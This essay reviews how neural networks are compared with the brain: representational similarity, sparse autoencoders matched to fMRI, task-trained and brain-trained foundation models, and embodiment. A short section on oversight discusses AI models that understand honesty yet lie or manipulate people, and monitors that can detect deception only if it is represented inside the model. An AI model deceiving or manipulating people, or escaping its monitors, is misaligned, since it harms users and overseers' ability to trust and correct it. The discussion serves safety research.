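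Text may be a better source of human concepts than photographs. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models that had to infer a concept from examples formed a stable structure that predicted human judgments and brain activity. This is encouraging for anyone looking for human concepts in language models, but it is a poor test of natural abstraction because the people who wrote the text had already divided the world into their own concepts. A system that learned mostly from experiments or sensors might not acquire those concepts.

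Researchers can also train a network to organize concepts more as people do. People organize knowledge in levels, from "pet dog" up to "animal", but vision models often fail to capture these levels, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*. To address this, Muttenthaler, Müller and Lampinen (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments and used it to retrain other vision models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this made the models more robust and better at generalizing. But similarity judgments constrain the distances between items, and the example of the elephant and the coin shows that distances do not determine the axes. The retrained networks may therefore still lack a separate, usable feature for each human concept.

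### Matching features with brain activity

A match between single features of a network and parts of the brain would be more informative than a similarity score for a whole layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of vision models and compared every feature's responses with every fMRI voxel's responses to the same photographs. The highest similarity was 0.76. When they matched each voxel to its most similar feature, the features responded to the kinds of content that the voxels' brain regions are known to respond to.

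The score of 0.76 is the highest among a very large number of feature-voxel pairs, so it is a poor guide to how well a typical feature matches. Choosing the best feature for each voxel also raises scores by chance, just as choosing the best pair of layers does. And because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, it can match a network's "face" feature even if the brain doesn't keep that feature separate from others.

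*BrainExplore* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders directly to fMRI data and found that stronger sparsity generally made the patterns easier to interpret. It combined measured responses with predicted responses to up to 120,000 more images. Predicted responses can contain only what the encoding model learned, so the measured ones are a better place to look for concepts that networks lack.

The evidence that individual features carry over between networks is also partial. Hebart found some dimensions that many vision models share, and labels for those may transfer to new models, but researchers would have to study the other dimensions again in each new model.

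### Shared concepts and oversight

Mineault and colleagues make the broadest case that neuroscience could help with AI safety. They note that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people handle unfamiliar situations well and can cooperate. One proposal is to train AI systems on brain data so that they represent the world more as people do, which should make them more robust and help them do what people intend. Another is to use neuroscience methods to inspect networks. Researchers could then tell whether a model gave a false answer out of ignorance or to deceive, and could suppress the features responsible for bad behavior.

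Mineault and colleagues acknowledge limits to what interpretability can borrow from neuroscience. Neuroscientists designed many of their tools for noisy recordings of a few cells, while an engineer can read every activation in a network without noise. Interpretability researchers may also have absorbed most of the useful ideas already. Mineault and colleagues see more unexplored potential in neuroscientists borrowing methods that have worked on networks.

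Shared concepts would make oversight easier, because a monitor can watch for deception only if the network's activity contains something that corresponds to deception and the monitor can find it. But a system can understand honesty and still lie, as a swindler does, and understanding what people believe and want would help it manipulate them. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and have many biases, and they recommend copying selected properties of the brain, such as robust perception, rather than the whole brain.

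More similarity to people does not reliably improve a model's behavior. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which models that were either very similar or very dissimilar to people learned new tasks from a few examples better than models in between. Making a very dissimilar model somewhat more similar to people could therefore make it worse at learning from a few examples.

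AI systems are hardest to oversee when they use concepts that people lack. ARC argues that training can produce knowledge that people, even with AI assistants, could acquire only with much more effort. A search guided by human labels or brain recordings would miss this knowledge, and the low reverse predictivity of current networks suggests that they may already contain much that such a search would miss. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody was looking for, but a person or another model then has to name them. A label that fits the highest-scoring images, as "animal" did for one of Mahner and colleagues' dimensions, still needs testing on cases where the network and people disagree.

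## Whether a model that predicts the brain explains it

Neuroscientists can agree on how well a network predicts brain activity and still disagree about whether it explains that activity, because they want different things from an explanation. Some want a mechanism whose parts correspond to parts of the brain. Others want to know why the brain works as it does, given what it has to do, and others want principles simple enough for a person to reason with.

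A single model can sometimes offer more than one of these. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with four variables, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recounts. Sodium flows into the cell quickly and potassium flows out slowly, and together they produce the spike. These flows actually occur in the cell, and a student can follow the equations that describe them. The parts of a task-trained network correspond only loosely to the brain's, and nobody can follow its millions of weights. Such a network is more useful for explaining why the brain works as it does.

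### Parts that match parts

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a standard for mechanistic models, and Grujičić applies it to vision in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Under this standard, a model explains object recognition if its variables map onto the representations, activities and organization of the brain's mechanism, and if the dependencies between the variables map onto causal relations in the brain. The model can leave out detail. For example, "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" omits almost all the chemistry but still describes how cells make proteins.

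Cao and Yamins argue that image networks already meet this standard. Much of the evidence comes from RSA, which requires researchers to choose how to measure the distance between two response patterns. Grujičić objects that RSA can't settle which mechanism the network and the brain share, because the result depends on that choice. Suppose three neurons fire 2, 4 and 6 spikes in response to a cat, 4, 8 and 12 to a dog, and 6, 4 and 2 to a truck. By correlation, the cat and dog patterns are identical, and the cat and truck patterns are exact opposites. By straight-line distance, the cat is closer to the truck (5.7) than to the dog (7.5). A researcher who uses correlation assumes that only the neurons' relative firing carries information, while one who uses straight-line distance assumes that their overall firing does too. These are different mechanisms, and RSA doesn't show which one the brain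 uses to recognize objects.

Grujičić is right that RSA alone leaves the mechanism open, but defenders of the networks can answer that other experiments can help narrow it down. For example, if the next brain area responds the same way when all its inputs double, correlation is the better measure. Thobani and colleagues used data from the animals to choose a mapping, and Qian and colleagues counted only the information that separates one category from another.

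The requirement about causal relations is a harder problem because similarity scores compare activity, and two systems can have matching activity at every stage even if the stages influence one another differently. The network that St-Yves and colleagues trained on fMRI predicted activity in V1 through V4 from separate branches, so nothing in it corresponded to signals passing from V1 to V4.

Grujičić also doubts that these networks show even how the brain could recognize objects, because engineers build them with little theory and the solutions they reach do little to narrow down how the ventral stream works. This seems too strong, since a network that labels photographs from their pixels proves that layers of simple filters are enough for that task. When Storrs and colleagues found that nine architectures matched human IT equally well, they suspected that the match depended on properties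 all nine shared. That hypothesis is about a type of mechanism and doesn't depend on the details of any one network.

### Why the brain is the way it is

Yamins and others in the shared-task tradition offer a different kind of explanation. They argue that IT neurons respond as they do because any system that recognizes objects in natural scenes has to represent them in roughly this way. This explanation depends on the contravariance principle, so it is weak when a task has many good solutions.

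Explaining a feature of the brain by a task is most convincing when adding the task to a network's training makes the feature appear and removing it makes the feature disappear. For example, grid cells align when networks are trained on path integration, but not when that task is removed. Networks trained without background noise also predicted the auditory cortex less well. The case is weaker for the visual cortex, which networks trained with and without labels predict about equally well. Experience with natural images clearly matters, but researchers can't say which task does.

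Serre and Pavlick (2025) point out in *From Prediction to Understanding* that engineers make networks more capable by adding data, weights and computing power, while a brain's capacity grows under the constraints of evolution and development. A network can keep getting better at prediction without acquiring the brain's mechanisms, which depend on the path evolution took. The vertebrate retina, for example, has its wiring in front of its light-sensitive cells. Octopuses see well with the wiring behind, so good vision doesn't require the vertebrate arrangement. Serre and Pavlick suggest starting from biologically grounded architectures and building evolutionary and developmental constraints into the models.

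### Principles a person can use

The essay in The Transmitter treats understanding as compression. A theory is a description that covers many observations and is short enough for a person to work through in their head. One equation, the ring attractor, accounts both for cells that track the direction an animal is facing and for path integration, which is keeping track of position from one's own movement. Newton's law of gravity covered every orbit, falling apples and the tides, although its predictions were barely better than those of the old Earth-centered astronomy, which had added circles upon circles to fit the planets.

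A model can predict very well without finding a law that would compress its data. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, Keyon Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial orbits, then trained a transformer to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to give the gravitational forces, its answers were nonsense, and the law they implied changed from one subset of the data to another. The true law was one line long and had generated all the training data. The rules that govern a brain are surely harder to find, so a network's accurate predictions of new brain recordings give little reason to think it has found them.

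The recipe for a task-trained network, meaning its architecture, its objective and the source of its training images, fits on a page. A person can reason about how changing one of these should change the result. But the recipe gives almost no information about what a particular neuron will do, so researchers have to run the network to find out.

### Models trained on the brain itself

Researchers can also train a large network directly on brain recordings from many animals or people, instead of on a task, and then adapt it to new individuals. They call such a network a foundation model of the brain. The no-miracles argument doesn't apply here, because the network was trained to imitate the neurons, so its resemblance to them is not a coincidence.

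The neuroscientists Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether accurate predictive models can lead to an explanation of the brain, and whether such an explanation has to include the body. Their exchange was published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such predictive models, according to *The Transmitter*'s report on the exchange, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

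The best evidence on the first question comes from mice. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a foundation model of the mouse visual cortex, based on recordings from about 135,000 neurons and trained on responses to natural videos. With a little extra data, it could predict responses in new mice. It also predicted responses to unfamiliar kinds of stimulus, such as noise patterns, and captured information about the neurons' cell types, branch shapes and connections.

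That last result is surprising because the model learned from activity, not anatomy. In such models, all the neurons share a set of patterns, and each neuron has its own weights on them. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that researchers can use these weights to predict which mouse visual area a neuron came from and to distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell. The weights thus correspond to anatomical features of the neurons, which is a step toward Kaplan and Craver's standard. But knowing that cells of one type respond alike does not show how their connections produce the response. Serre and Pavlick likewise conclude that the match with anatomy is partial and doesn't reveal how the circuits compute.

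Different animals that perform the same movement have similar patterns of activity across their neurons, so these models can pool their data and transfer between animals. The essay on why the models work compares this to a chatbot, which can learn from many authors because they all use the same letters and grammar. The transfer is itself a finding because it shows that common rules exist, although it doesn't show what they are.

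The largest effort so far to predict human brain activity is TRIBE v2, which Meta announced in March 2026 in *Introducing TRIBE v2*. It is the successor to the model that won the 2025 Algonauts challenge, and Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI. Researchers used it to simulate classic localizer experiments, which find a specialized brain region by comparing its responses to two kinds of stimulus, such as faces and objects. The simulations reproduced the known results, which is a good check on the model. It would be more impressive if the model predicted a new result that a later scan confirmed, but even that would show where the brain responds rather than how.

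Stanford University plans a more varied dataset. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life to one model. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, while researchers record their brain activity with fMRI and then MEG. Collecting the data will take five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether the model is feasible or useful. Yamins, who made the case for task-trained networks, also supports training on brain data. In Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, he says the aim is something like a large language model that captures how brain circuits process information and make decisions,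 rather than any one person's memories.

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments, predicts the choices of new participants better than classical cognitive models do. Fine-tuning also made its internal activity more similar to human fMRI activity. But Serre and Pavlick cite critics who found that it sometimes predicts well even without any information about the task. It can do this by using patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. A person who didn't know the task could not do it this way. Researchers found the problem only by removing the input that was supposed to matter, as with the text decoders that scored just as well on a blank scan.

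### One black box for another

Serre and Pavlick warn that without evidence of real mechanisms, neuroscientists risk replacing one black box, the brain, with another of similar complexity. The essay on neural foundation models makes the same point with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw a useless map as large as their empire.

Researchers can inspect an artificial network more thoroughly than a brain, which is the reply to the objection that the network is just a second black box. They can read every unit, delete any connection and run the same trial a thousand times, none of which is possible in a living brain. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends perturbing and studying AI models much as biologists do flies or mice, although nobody built the models to explain the brain.

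Networks that remain hard to understand have already helped researchers reach findings that a person can state in a sentence. Examples are Walker and Sinz's discovery that many mouse V1 neurons prefer corners and checkerboards, and Tuckute and colleagues' finding about surprisal in the language network. In both cases, the researchers used the network to choose an experiment, and the experiment produced the finding.

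Studying the inside of a network can also suggest hypotheses about the brain. Serre and Pavlick describe language models in which adding one direction to the activity for "good" produces "bad", and adding another produces the Spanish "bueno". The same directions work in many contexts. If people store meanings in a similar way, the difference between the brain's responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference between its responses to "hot" and "cold". Researchers can test this with brain recordings.

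However, interpreting the models takes further work. One group fitted a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on calcium imaging, which records neurons by their fluorescence, to find features that people could understand. The Transmitter calls it ironic that scientists now need models to understand their models.

Lesioning a model raises a more serious problem, because a model that learned only from observation may have learned the wrong causal relationships. Adeli (2026) presents Noema, a model that predicts fMRI responses to images and can also predict activity in some brain regions from activity in others. A researcher can change the predicted activity in one region and see how the model's predictions for other regions change. Adeli compared these simulated changes with how activity in real regions varies together when a person sees the same image several times. Noema reproduced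 the correlations better than a ridge regression did.

But regions can vary together without affecting one another. Suppose activity in two regions rises by 10% whenever the viewer is more alert, but neither region sends signals to the other. A model trained to predict one from the other will learn this correlation. If a researcher then lowers the first region's activity by 10% in the model, the predicted activity of the second will fall too, but silencing the first region in the real brain would leave the second unchanged. Since the image stays the same across repeated viewings, the correlations that Adeli used may well reflect fluctuations of this kind. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how regions interact, which is reasonable as long as somebody then tests them in a brain.

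### Whether the model needs a body

Most of these models treat the brain as a system that turns stimuli into responses. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that this leaves out too much. It describes a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream toward a rock. The flow around the rock and the mechanics of the trout's body produce the movement, without any neural activity. A network that learned to swim from videos of fish might compute movements that a real fish's body produces passively. Tracking an animal's joint positions isn't enough either, because the brain controls muscles, which produce forces.

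The opposing argument is that the body is just another transformation between the brain and the world, which a model could learn from enough data. *Why neural foundation models work* accepts this in principle but suggests that learning the transformation would be intractable in practice, because it changes with attention, the state of the body and perhaps everything the animal has experienced.

How much it matters that a model lacks a body depends on what the model is meant to explain. When a monkey sits still and sees a photograph for a tenth of a second, its body has little influence on the first spikes in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. But motor cortex helps control movement, so a model of it without muscles leaves out the purpose of its activity. Foundation models trained on human MRI recordings may be particularly weak here, because people have to lie still in the scanner and the recordings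 therefore contain little information about how moving changes what a person senses.

The fruit fly is the most promising case for a model with a body. Researchers have mapped the connections between neurons throughout its brain and nerve cord and have built physical simulations of its body. They can combine the two and test how the simulated fly recovers from a step on uneven ground. Because each simulated neuron would stand for a known cell, they could also silence the same neuron in the simulation and in a living fly, then check whether both flies stumble in the same way.
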